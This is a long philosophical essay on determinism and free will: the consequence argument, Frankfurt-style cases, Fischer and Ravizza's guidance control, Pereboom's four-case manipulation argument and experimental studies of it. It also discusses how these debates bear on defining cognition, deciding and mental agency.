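# Determinism, free will and the definition of cognition and mental agency

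## Determinism, free will and the unsettled definition of cognition

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Philosophers have long argued over whether people could have free will in a deterministic world. Compatibilists hold that they could, and incompatibilists hold that they could not, whether or not our own world is deterministic. Cognitive scientists use the term "cognition" for the processes they study, such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding, but they have never agreed on a definition of it.

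The free will debate bears on the definition of cognition wherever a mental process seems to be something a person does. Working out a restaurant bill is an activity in this sense, while having a tune run through one's head usually is not. Anyone defining deciding or reasoning has to explain this difference or assume an explanation without stating it. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree over the words that come naturally in such an explanation ("control", "up to her", "could have concluded otherwise"), so a definition of a mental capacity can imply a position on free will without its author noticing.

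### What determinism is

In 1983 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, a leading contemporary incompatibilist, defined determinism as a pair of claims, which *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann, 2025) quotes. The first is that for every instant there is a proposition that expresses the state of the world at that instant. The second is that any such proposition, together with the laws of nature, entails every other. The entailment runs both ways in time, so tonight's state of the world, together with the laws, also fixes what happened in 1900.

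Determinism is a claim about laws, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), people easily confuse it with several other claims. It does not imply that anyone could predict the future, because there may be laws that no finite mind could know. Nor does it imply physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because nonphysical minds could obey exceptionless laws, and some events in a purely physical world could happen by chance. It also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, since a cause can make its effect probable without guaranteeing it.

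Determinism is most easily confused with fatalism. A fatalist reasons that if it is already true that I will stay at home tomorrow, then I must stay at home. The conditional "if it is true that I will stay, then I will stay" is necessary, but it does not follow that my staying is necessary. Determinism involves laws as well as truths about the future, so an incompatibilist may still be right, but needs an argument that does not repeat the fatalist's mistake. Deliberation is also still among the causes of action if determinism is true. If a woman raises her hand because she chose to, then her hand would have stayed down without that choice, even in a deterministic world. The contrary idea, that determinism leaves deliberation with no effect on action, is called "bypassing".

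Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. In *Free Will*, the philosopher Derk Pereboom compares three interpretations of quantum mechanics that treat the theory as a description of reality. In David Bohm's interpretation, hidden variables make the world deterministic. In the spontaneous-collapse theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle has a small probability per unit of time of jumping to a localised state, and no prior state determines where. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory is deterministic, although events appear random to an observer inside one of the worlds. Even if particles behave indeterministically, the indeterminism might almost disappear at the level of neurons. Pereboom points out that if every action were 99.9 per cent probable given its causes, the indeterminism would make no practical difference.

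### The consequence argument

Many philosophers regard the consequence argument as the best case for incompatibilism. According to this argument, if determinism is true, everything people do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody has a choice about either, so nobody has a choice about what follows from them.

Van Inwagen formalized the idea in several ways, and the most discussed version uses an operator, N. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody has ever had any choice about whether it is. Rule alpha permits inferring N*p* from □*p*, where □ means logical necessity. Rule beta permits inferring N*q* from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*). In van Inwagen's example of beta, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether, if it does, life on earth ends, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

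Let H describe the whole state of the world at some time before any agents existed, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that Maria decided this morning to keep her job.

1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism amounts to.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This restates line 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)). From line 2, by alpha.
4. NH. Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P). From lines 3 and 4, by beta.
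6. NL. Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. From lines 5 and 6, by beta.

So nobody, including Maria, had a choice about whether she would decide to keep her job. The argument applies to mental acts as well because P can be any truth. When incompatibilists conclude that no one in a deterministic world can do anything other than what they actually do, "doing" has to include deciding, choosing and all other forms of mental agency.

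In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in beta. Together with alpha, it yields a further rule, agglomeration, which lets us infer N(*p* & *q*) from N*p* and N*q*. "If *p*, then if *q*, then both *p* and *q*" is a logical truth, so alpha lets us put an N in front of it, and two applications of beta then give N(*p* & *q*). But suppose nobody tossed a fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since no one can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. Yet somebody did have a choice about its landing neither way, because a toss would have changed that. Agglomeration is therefore invalid, and since alpha looks undeniable, beta must be rejected.

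Van Inwagen accepted the result and changed the operator. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that, had they done so, it might have been false. The word "might" resolves the coin case, because somebody was able to toss the coin and it might then have landed heads, so the truth that it did not land heads was never untouchable. Van Inwagen has said he is less confident in the new rule than he once was in the old one. Hausmann thinks he is too modest, and derives the new rule from the standard logic of counterfactual conditionals with some added rules for quantifiers. Hausmann also takes a simpler rule from David Widerker and Alexander Pruss that shows the main reasoning. If *p* would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things they are able to do, and *p* entails *q*, then *q* would still be true as well. The conclusion follows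 in one step when *p* is the past and the laws together and *q* is Maria's decision.

If that is right, the argument is valid and the dispute is about its premises. The compatibilist philosopher David Lewis had already challenged them in 1981. Suppose, he argued, that determinism is true, and that I kept my hand down at a meeting although I was able to raise it. Had I raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different. Incompatibilists find this absurd, since nobody can change the past or the laws. Lewis answered that the objection confuses two abilities. One is the ability to do something that would *cause* a law to be different, which would be incredible. The other is the ability to do something such that, *if* I did it, a law would have been slightly different, just enough for history to diverge shortly before my decision. This second ability is much less incredible,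 and it is all that compatibilists need. Applied to the repaired argument, Lewis's point becomes a denial that the laws are untouchable, because untouchability concerns what might have been the case, not what anyone would have caused.

Lewis's reply defeats the charge of absurdity, but it requires rejecting the natural thought that people can do only what is consistent with the actual past and laws. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends a version of that thought, which he credits to Carl Ginet, that our freedom is freedom to add to the given past. Compatibilists also still need an account of what an ability is. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, sides with Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. To fix this, she proposes a broadly conditional account of abilities,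 in the family of "she can if she would, were she to try", but incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts. Lewis left the outline of another account when he died in 2001. As Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat*, he proposed that someone is able to do a thing if and only if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". Much of the disagreement is about whether to hold fixed the entire past and all the laws when calling someone able, or only some smaller set of facts about the person and her surroundings.

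### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

Pereboom distinguishes four senses of "free will": the ability either to act or to refrain; the ability to act without causes beyond one's control determining the act; the ability to respond to reasons; and whatever control a person needs in order to be morally responsible. Hardly anyone denies that people respond to reasons. The dispute is about the ability to refrain, and about the control a person would need to deserve blame simply for knowingly doing wrong, apart from any good the blame might do. Pereboom calls this kind of deserving "basic desert".

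Libertarians are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and conclude that determinism is false. Hard determinists accept determinism and deny that people have free will. Few of today's free will sceptics are hard determinists, because few claim to know that determinism is true. They hold that people lack the free will needed to deserve praise or blame, whether or not determinism is true. Among them, Pereboom thinks it highly unlikely that anyone has this kind of free will, and Galen Strawson thinks it impossible.

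Philosophers within these camps also disagree about what responsibility requires. Some require leeway, the ability to do otherwise. Van Inwagen's *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) defends the view that nobody is responsible for what they have done unless, on some occasion, they were able to act otherwise than they did. Others require that a person be the source of what she does, and many of them were influenced by a story that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Black, who can control Jones's brain, would intervene if Jones were about to decide differently, but never needs to. Jones seems responsible although he seems to have had no alternative, so Frankfurt concluded that responsibility does not require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, attributes the story's appeal to a fallacy: Black could take away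 Jones's ability to decide otherwise but never does, so Jones still has it and is merely at constant risk of losing it.

The table applies each position to Maria's decision to keep her job.

| | Leeway version | Source version |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | She could have decided otherwise, since she would have done so had her reasons been suitably different. | The decision was hers because it came from her own reasoning and values, whatever caused those. |
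| Libertarianism | She could have decided otherwise with the past and the laws exactly as they were. | Nothing outside her was sufficient for the decision. It began with her. |
| Scepticism | She was never able to decide otherwise in the sense that desert requires. | Causes or chance beyond her control ultimately account for the decision. |

The most detailed source compatibilist account is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which requires that an act issue from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. Libertarians have a harder task, since they must explain how anyone can control a decision that nothing determines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sorts their answers by what they take to cause a free act. The simplest event-causal theory takes a good compatibilist account and adds the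 requirement that the decision not be determined in advance. For example, Elena recognizes that she has stronger reasons for one option than for another, and this causes her to choose it, but until she decides there is some chance that she will not. Critics object that this makes her decision a matter of luck, because two worlds could be identical up to the moment of decision and then differ, and nothing about Elena would explain the difference. Agent-causal libertarians answer that Elena herself, as distinct from any event in her mind, causes the decision.

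Ginet identifies a basic action by a certain feel, as if one were directly making the thing happen, rather than by its causes. His own concessions leave the theory open to the obvious objection that someone could produce an event with that feel by stimulating a person's brain, and such an event would hardly be the person's doing.

These differences matter for any definition of mental control. A compatibilist and an event-causal libertarian can agree that a decision is under Elena's control when her recognition of reasons brings it about in a suitable way. They disagree only about whether the process must leave a chance of a different result. An agent-causal libertarian does not share this account of control with either of them.

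### Cognition without a definition

Cognitive scientists have no agreed account of what cognition is, and their dispute over the definition developed largely apart from the one about free will. Akagi (2017) observes in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* that they broadly agree on which disciplines make up their field and which topics belong to it. Part of the difficulty is that the word "cognition" has a narrow use and a wide one. In the narrow use, it means something like rational thought, as opposed to perception and emotion. The wide use, which spread in the late twentieth century, covers everything cognitive scientists properly study, including perception, emotion and the control of movement. The disputes concern the wide use. Since the 1980s, researchers have seriously defended the claims that plants, microbes and groups of people have cognition, and that a person's cognitive processes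 can extend into the tools they use.

Some philosophers hope to settle such questions with a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cognition meets and nothing else does. Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can currently supply one. He first asks whether the mark is meant to capture the everyday notion of cognition or a scientific kind. The everyday notion is unlikely to yield a mark, because intuitions differ so much (in one Swiss survey, 44 per cent of respondents held that robots are genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent that they are not) and because psychologists' leading theories of concepts give no role to strictly necessary conditions. A mark of the everyday notion would also be of little use to science. People ordinarily think of memory as one thing, for example, but psychologists have had to divide it into many.

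A scientific mark of the cognitive would have to come from cognitive science, where Facchin finds rival research traditions with incompatible implicit definitions of cognition. Some treat cognition as independent of the environment, others as essentially dependent on it. Some hold that it requires internal representations, and others deny this. Experiments do not decide between the traditions, because each side can redescribe the other's findings and because they disagree over which findings are about cognition. Facchin limits his conclusion to the present state of the field and allows that the traditions might one day merge, or that one might win.

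Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, thinks the lack of a definition does no harm, just as biologists' inability to define life does not harm biology. He recommends pluralism about the uses of "cognition" rather than a search for one natural kind behind them. Facchin can accept that as advice about research. He objects only to the idea that all the rival definitions could be partly right at once, because cognition cannot both depend and not depend on the environment.

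Akagi proposes instead that a good account of cognition should describe and explain the variation in expert judgement, not correct it. It would sort processes into those experts generally agree are cognitive (such as visual processing), those they generally agree are not, and those they disagree about (such as the responses of plants), and it would show which commitments produce the disagreement. He calls such an account "ecumenical" and one that takes sides "sectarian". His proposal goes further than calling the word "cognition" vague or ambiguous. He wants an account to model disagreements like the one between two people who agree on exactly how cloudy a day is but not on whether to call it cloudy. Facchin points out that a later account of Akagi's along these lines does not settle which things are cognitive or which research to pursue. That is a serious limitation for a scientist awarding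 a grant, but much less serious for someone who wants to define deciding or reasoning in terms both sides could use, since they first need to know where the sides disagree.

Akagi's experts disagree about representation, bodies, environments and which organisms count as cognitive, but not about determinism. The question of free will arises for particular capacities, those that seem to involve the thinker doing something.

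### Mental action and the causal theory

A mental action is something a thinker does in thought, such as calculating a sum, rather than something that merely happens in the mind. Mental agency is the capacity for such actions. Pereboom counts decisions as mental actions. A student in a dull lecture also acts mentally, without moving her body, whether she pays attention or plans dinner. The relation to a mental event that makes it the thinker's own doing can be called "mental control". Philosophers still disagree about what that relation is.

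Most philosophers begin from a general theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Both explained action through intention. If a man turns on a light and alerts a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still something he did, because what he did was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Davidson's work became the basis for the standard causal theory. On this theory, something is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by desires, beliefs and intentions that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

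Causal theorists include the phrase "in the right way" to exclude deviant causal chains. Suppose a man wants to forget an appointment, and the wish upsets him so much that the appointment slips his mind. His desire caused what he desired, but he did not *do* the forgetting. How to exclude such chains is the most serious problem for the causal theory.

David Velleman objected instead that the theory leaves the agent out. He argued that a person can disown any of the desires that move her, so causation by those desires does not amount to her taking part. He looked for a motive that no agent could disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that a desire cannot fill the role of an agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. Mele also held that an agent who acts on a motive she rejects still takes part, though defectively. His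 reply is persuasive as a defence of a modest theory that explains what it is to act intentionally and leaves self-government and freedom for separate treatment.

The causal theory requires that mental states cause the action but leaves open whether they make it inevitable, so both compatibilists and event-causal libertarians can use it. Ginet and the agent-causal libertarians would reject it whether or not determinism were true, because they think an agent's power to start an action is more than causation by her mental states.

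### A test of neutrality

A definition of a mental capacity is neutral if someone can apply it without first settling whether determinism is true or whether it rules out free will. A psychologist who uses a neutral definition of deciding needs no view about quantum mechanics or the consequence argument to establish that Maria decided to keep her job.

Even definitions in ordinary words can fail this test. Suppose that to decide is to settle which of several open options one will take. Ginet's principle suggests a reading on which an option is open only if taking it would continue the actual past in accordance with the actual laws of nature. On that reading, Maria has several open options only if determinism is false. It follows that nobody in a deterministic world has ever decided anything, and that psychologists could not record a decision until physicists had shown that determinism is false.

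Compatibilists read "open" differently. On their reading, resigning is open to Maria because she would resign if she chose to, and would choose to if her reasons were suitably different. She and her colleagues can establish that without using physics. But if "open" also means that she is *able* to resign, the definition contains a compatibilist account of ability, and an incompatibilist has to reject it.

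One possible reply is that each side is right in its own sense of "can". Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer held that "can" means compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts count. An Estonian who has not learned Finnish can speak it, given how quickly she could learn it, but cannot, given that she has not learned it. Van Inwagen rejects this reply. He maintains that he and Lewis both mean by "able" what ordinary speakers mean when they deliberate, so one of the two is wrong. If he is right, leaving "open" for each side to interpret does not make a definition neutral, and a neutral definition needs a different condition.

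One candidate concerns what the thinker knows. An option is epistemically open to Maria if she does not know whether she will take it and has no settled belief that rules it out. This can be true in a deterministic world or a chancy one, and it can be checked without knowing which kind of world it is, so the revised definition passes the test, though an incorrect definition could pass too. Some incompatibilists concede that people in a deterministic world make choices, and that the choices have effects, and deny only that anyone makes them freely. They can accept the revised definition as it stands. An incompatibilist who thinks that deciding itself requires real alternatives will answer that the definition describes only how deciding seems to the person who does it.

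## A decision steered by someone else

Incompatibilists who hold that deciding requires real alternatives must account for the story of Jones, who seems to decide for himself although he could not have decided anything else. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) used the story to argue against a principle that both compatibilists and incompatibilists had accepted, that moral responsibility for an act requires the ability to act otherwise.

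Frankfurt thought the principle looked plausible because of the examples people use. In ordinary cases of coercion or hypnosis, whatever leaves a person without alternatives also makes him act. To separate the two, Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something for his own reasons and then hears that he will suffer terribly unless he does it. If the threat frightens him so much that he forgets his decision, he acts because of the threat and is not responsible. But he may act only on his original decision, even though the threat would have made him act if he had not already decided. Frankfurt considered such a man fully responsible. An opponent can object that the man could still have defied the threat, and Frankfurt introduced Black to answer that objection.

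Black could intervene with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers pick whichever they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Black never has to intervene, so Jones decides and acts just as he would have without Black. The lack of alternatives contributed nothing to the decision, so Frankfurt thought it unreasonable to excuse Jones because of it.

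It matters that Black would interfere with Jones's decision and not only with what Jones does afterwards. In an older example from John Locke, a man wakes in a locked room with someone he longs to see, and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes staying from deciding to stay. The man could not have left, but he could have decided to try. Unlike Jones, he therefore had an alternative to his mental act.

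### How Black knows what Jones will decide

Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet based the best-known objection to the story on this detail. If the sign determines what Jones will decide, his decision has a determining cause, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible for it. If it does not, Jones could show the sign that reassures Black and then decide the other way, too late for Black to stop him, so he had an alternative.

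In his reply, John Martin Fischer accepts that the sign determines the decision. Cohen explains in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument* that Fischer tries to show only that if determinism rules out responsibility, it does not do so by eliminating alternatives. Black stays idle, so his presence cannot excuse Jones, even if it leaves Jones with only one option. This conclusion is more modest than Frankfurt's, because determinism might still excuse Jones for some other reason.

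Other defenders rewrite the story so that nothing determines the decision. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* gives the 2014 version of one such story, in which Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only if he first paid them a certain level of attention, which he can do at will. Even then, he might decide to cheat. Unknown to Joe, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him decide to cheat if he paid that much attention. Joe never does, and he decides to cheat without the device acting. His inattention at one moment does not determine his decision, since he could become attentive a moment later, but the device leaves him no way to decide otherwise.

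Joe did have one alternative. If he had paid attention, the device would have taken over and he would have escaped blame. Pereboom replies that this alternative cannot be what makes Joe blameworthy, because Joe did not know that paying attention would free him from blame. An incompatibilist can answer that Joe is to blame for failing to pay attention, which he could have avoided, and that any blame for the decision derives from that failure.

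*Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), by Alfred Mele and David Robb, describes a case in which Black doesn't rely on a sign of what Jones will decide. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision Black wants at a set moment unless Jones makes it on his own at that moment. The process also blocks every neural route to a different decision. Critics doubt that blocking every route but one differs from determining which one Jones takes.

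Some compatibilists also reject Frankfurt's argument. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, keeps the principle and calls the argument bad. One way to keep it is to distinguish general abilities from the opportunity to use them. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car still has the ability to drive, but no opportunity to use it. Similarly, Black doesn't remove Jones's general ability to decide otherwise, and neither would determinism. Incompatibilists reply that responsibility requires more than a general ability.

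Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether Jones is a counterexample, and they still disagree. Most agree that he made a decision, but disagree about whether he had an alternative and whether he deserves blame for it. The exceptions are some agent-causal libertarians, who hold that every action requires alternatives. On their view, Jones did not act if he really had no alternative, and nobody in a deterministic world ever performs an action, mental or bodily.

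### Guidance control

If Frankfurt is right, an account of control should describe the process that actually produced a decision, as Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory does. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) contrasts guidance control with "regulative control", which includes access to alternatives. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner named Sally is driving a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, as her instructor wants, but he would have taken over if she had started to go anywhere else. Sally therefore has guidance control of the car without regulative control.

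A person has guidance control of an act if and only if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" here means the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. We test whether it is responsive by keeping the kind of process fixed and imagining different reasons. Situations in which Black takes over do not count, because a different process would then produce the decision. Jones's own deliberation can therefore be responsive even though he has no access to any situation in which it leads him to decide otherwise.

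Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the details. Moderate responsiveness has two parts:

- *Regular receptivity.* There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognizes that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
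- *Weak reactivity.* There is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. The table extends their example to four buyers. Each actually paid $50, could have raised any sum, and recognizes some moral reasons.

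| Buyer | If the ticket cost $5 million | If it cost $6 million | If the concert hall were on fire | Moderately responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sees a sufficient reason not to buy, and does not | The same | The same | Yes |
| Ben | Sees a sufficient reason not to buy, and does not | Sees no such reason, and buys | Sees a sufficient reason not to buy, and does not | No. The pattern makes no sense. |
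| Clara | Sees a sufficient reason not to buy, but buys | The same | The same, as in every other possible situation | No. She never acts on the reasons she sees. |
| David | Sees a sufficient reason not to buy, but buys | The same | Sees a sufficient reason not to buy, and does not | Yes. One reaction is enough. |

David is an awkward case because only a disaster would stop him from buying. He passes because Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Mele objected with the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred would leave the house if it were on fire, so on their theory he is responsible for staying in. Fischer replied that he was open to a stronger requirement, under which reacting only to extreme reasons would not be enough.

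Receptivity is also a problem for the theory. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about his victim's pain. His mechanism is receptive and reactive across a wide range of situations, so he appears to have guidance control of the slap, even though he could not recognize the reason against it. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a strange pattern is not understandable, but then Tony would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, including people whose pain he does take into account. A process can therefore respond to reasons in general but be insensitive to the one that matters on a given occasion. Todd and Tognazzini suggest repairing the theory by requiring that the person be able to recognize the actual reason.

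The mechanism must also be the person's own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually during their moral education. Someone who has done this believes that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for reactions such as blame and praise, and she bases both beliefs on the evidence.

The condition about blame and praise is a problem for a neutral account of mental control. Mele describes Phil, who comes under the influence of the philosopher Ted Honderich and no longer sees himself as a fair target for blame or praise. Phil is otherwise as capable as anyone, but he fails the ownership condition and so lacks guidance control of his decisions. Any free will sceptic who applied her scepticism to herself would lack it too. An account that denies sceptics control of their minds because of their philosophical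 views could hardly be acceptable to both sides. Fischer was willing to consider dropping the condition. The account would then require that people see their choices as effective, on good evidence, and that their deliberation responds to reasons. An observer could establish both without knowing whether determinism is true.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom accepts that people can meet conditions like these in a deterministic world. His four-case argument is meant to show that meeting them is not enough for responsibility. In every case Plum decides to kill White for personal advantage, and only the origin of the decision varies. The decision always satisfies several compatibilist requirements. It is in character for Plum, who is often selfish. The desire he acts on is not irresistible, and he wants to be moved by it. His deliberation is reasons-responsive, since he would have decided differently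 if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He is also generally able to govern his conduct by moral reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason about his situation. This puts him into a strongly egoistic frame of reasoning, which determines that he will decide to kill White. He would not have done so if they had left him alone.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason egoistically. In his present circumstances, this determines the decision.
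3. Plum's community trained him to reason in the same way, and finished before he was able to resist or change the training. Again his circumstances and character determine the decision.
4. Plum grew up in normal circumstances in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature determine his egoistic reasoning and his decision.

Pereboom specifies that the brain processes realizing Plum's reasoning and decision are identical in all four cases. He finds it intuitive that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and argues that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. In his view, it cannot matter whether the neuroscientists intervened seconds or decades before the decision. He also thinks it cannot matter that nobody manipulates Plum in Case 4, because Plum would be just as blameless in Case 1 or Case 2 if a machine that had formed by chance had done the neuroscientists'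 work. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he decides.

This argument supports source incompatibilism, the view that determinism excludes responsibility because it prevents people from being the source of their actions in the right way. It does not depend on the consequence argument or on any claim about alternatives, so its supporters can agree with Frankfurt about Jones. Fischer had already shown how an incompatibilist could do this in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Black would have interfered with Jones but never does, whereas in a deterministic world the determining causes are part of the actual history of every decision. Pereboom arrives at scepticism by also arguing that we have no good reason to believe in the kind of undetermined source that libertarians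 describe.

He nevertheless calls Plum's decision a basic mental action. On his view, Plum deliberates, weighs reasons and makes up his mind in all four cases, but lacks the control that basic desert requires. If so, a definition of deciding can describe a weaker kind of control than the one compatibilists and incompatibilists dispute, and a sceptic can accept that definition.

### Hard-line and soft-line replies

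Michael McKenna divides the compatibilist replies into two groups. Soft-liners say Plum is responsible in some of the cases and not in others. Hard-liners say he is responsible in all of them, or at least that nobody has shown he is not.

Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that a soft-liner must find a plausible compatibilist condition that Plum meets in some cases but not others. One candidate from Fischer's theory is ownership of the reasoning mechanism, since someone whose reasoning has just been altered from outside has had no chance to take responsibility for it. Pereboom replies that Plum owns his reasoning about as much in Case 1 as in Case 2, so ownership cannot distinguish the two cases.

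Other soft-liners doubt that Plum is much of an agent in Case 1. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* concludes that Pereboom's argument is untenable and that compatibilism survives it. In the version she examined, from Pereboom's earlier book, the neuroscientists controlled Plum's mental states from moment to moment, and it is hard to tell whether he decides anything. Pereboom later reduced the manipulation to a single press of a button. Stubbing a toe or hearing that one's team has lost can also affect how a person reasons, and nobody thinks such events end agency. But the comparison also weakens Pereboom's case, because people who reason selfishly after stubbing a toe do not seem blameless. A milder intervention makes it clearer that Plum decides for himself, but less obvious that he should escape blame.

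*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) also targets Case 1, defending the claim in its title. If that claim is true, Plum's innocence in Case 1 can be explained by the manipulation undermining his intentional agency. This explanation does not apply to people in a deterministic world, who act intentionally all the time. Pereboom could respond by starting from Case 2, where Plum has been the same sort of person all his life and his agency is much harder to deny.

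McKenna prefers the hard line and runs the argument in reverse, starting from Case 4. He says it is reasonable, before hearing about any neuroscientists, to think it unclear whether Plum is blameless in that case. If no relevant difference separates the cases, it is equally unclear in Case 1. Pereboom answers by distinguishing agnostics who consider the inquiry closed from those who are undecided but open to considerations that might settle the matter. A manipulation case could be such a consideration. Pereboom thinks this open attitude is the rational one to start with, and that someone who has it cannot simply extend her uncertainty to Case 1.

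His distinction blocks McKenna's shortcut but does not settle the issue. An open-minded inquirer may also count the apparent responsibility of ordinary people against her first impression of Case 1. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), McKenna accepts that his position requires resisting an attractive intuition. Sofia Jeppsson, another hard-liner, tries to weaken the intuition by considering the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Moore objects to giving that perspective so much weight in both deterministic and manipulated cases.

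### Experiments on manipulated agents

Both kinds of reply would be easier to assess if we knew which feature of manipulation makes its victim seem blameless. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) investigated this in seven experiments, reported in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. Each experiment included 480 American participants recruited online. They excluded another 121 to 202 people each time, mostly for failing a comprehension question or using the same internet address as someone else.

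Each participant read one version of one of six stories. In the Manhattan story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table into another man, who dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each party was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into one responsibility score.

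The manipulated killers scored 3.52 on average, and the killers set off by an animal, an object or a robot scored 5.74. The other six experiments added the features of a full manipulator one at a time. The second party's score did not change significantly with whether the first party was human, acted intentionally or foresaw the effect on the second. Three other features lowered the score. The table gives the averages for stories in which the second party intended the death.

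| What the first person did | Score without this feature | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's act, instead of merely foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intended the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassed the second person's normal reasoning, instead of changing the surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect. On the free will question alone, it lowered the average from 5.23 to 2.78. Murray and Lombrozo also checked whether the scores fell merely because two people shared the responsibility. In several experiments, the tourist's score fell when the businessman intended the death, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. This effect was about as large as the manipulator's effect on the victim's score, except in the two experiments that involved bypassing, where the manipulator's effect was significantly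 larger.

They explain the pattern by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's mind. Someone who intends a result will usually bring it about even if circumstances change, so the result depends more on what she wants and less on what anyone else in the chain wants. The drug makes Cedric's death depend on the tourist's plan and hardly at all on the businessman's desires and deliberation.

Murray and Lombrozo conclude that manipulation arguments fail if they rest on ordinary intuitions. The only kind of manipulation that brought the killer's score below the midpoint of the scale involved bypassing, and determinism as such does not bypass anyone's reasoning. This conclusion fits the drugged businessman better than it fits Plum. The businessman still acts on a desire and an intention, but the drug implanted the desire without any reasoning on his part. Plum reasons his way to his decision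 even in Case 1, and in Cases 2 and 3 nobody interferes with him while he does so. Some of the difference in scores may also arise because the businessman who is about to be scalded reveals that he would rather kill than be burned, while the drugged businessman reveals nothing about what he is normally like. Chandra Sripada's earlier research suggests that people consider whether an act expresses the kind of person someone really is.

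Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's own cases in 2013. As Murray and Lombrozo report, his participants gave each of the four cases significantly different ratings of free will, responsibility and blame, and the average fell below the midpoint only when someone manipulated Plum directly and intentionally. A brain tumour with the same effects reduced the ratings significantly less than a human manipulator did, which counts against Pereboom's claim that a machine without a designer would excuse Plum just as well. Pereboom can reply that people may respond to a difference that does not justify treating the cases differently. But his argument begins from an intuition about Case 1, and he needs a reason to trust that intuition while dismissing people's intuitions about Cases 2 and 3.

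## Deliberating while believing the outcome is determined

Professor Plum's story does not require him to know that causes beyond his control determine his decision. A convinced determinist, however, believes this about all her decisions, including the one she is trying to make. "Deliberation-compatibilists" think that she can still deliberate rationally, and "deliberation-incompatibilists" think that she cannot. These positions do not correspond to those in the free will debate. Pereboom, for example, is a free will sceptic, but the *Précis* notes that his 2014 book gives an account of how people who believe that their actions are causally determined can deliberate rationally.

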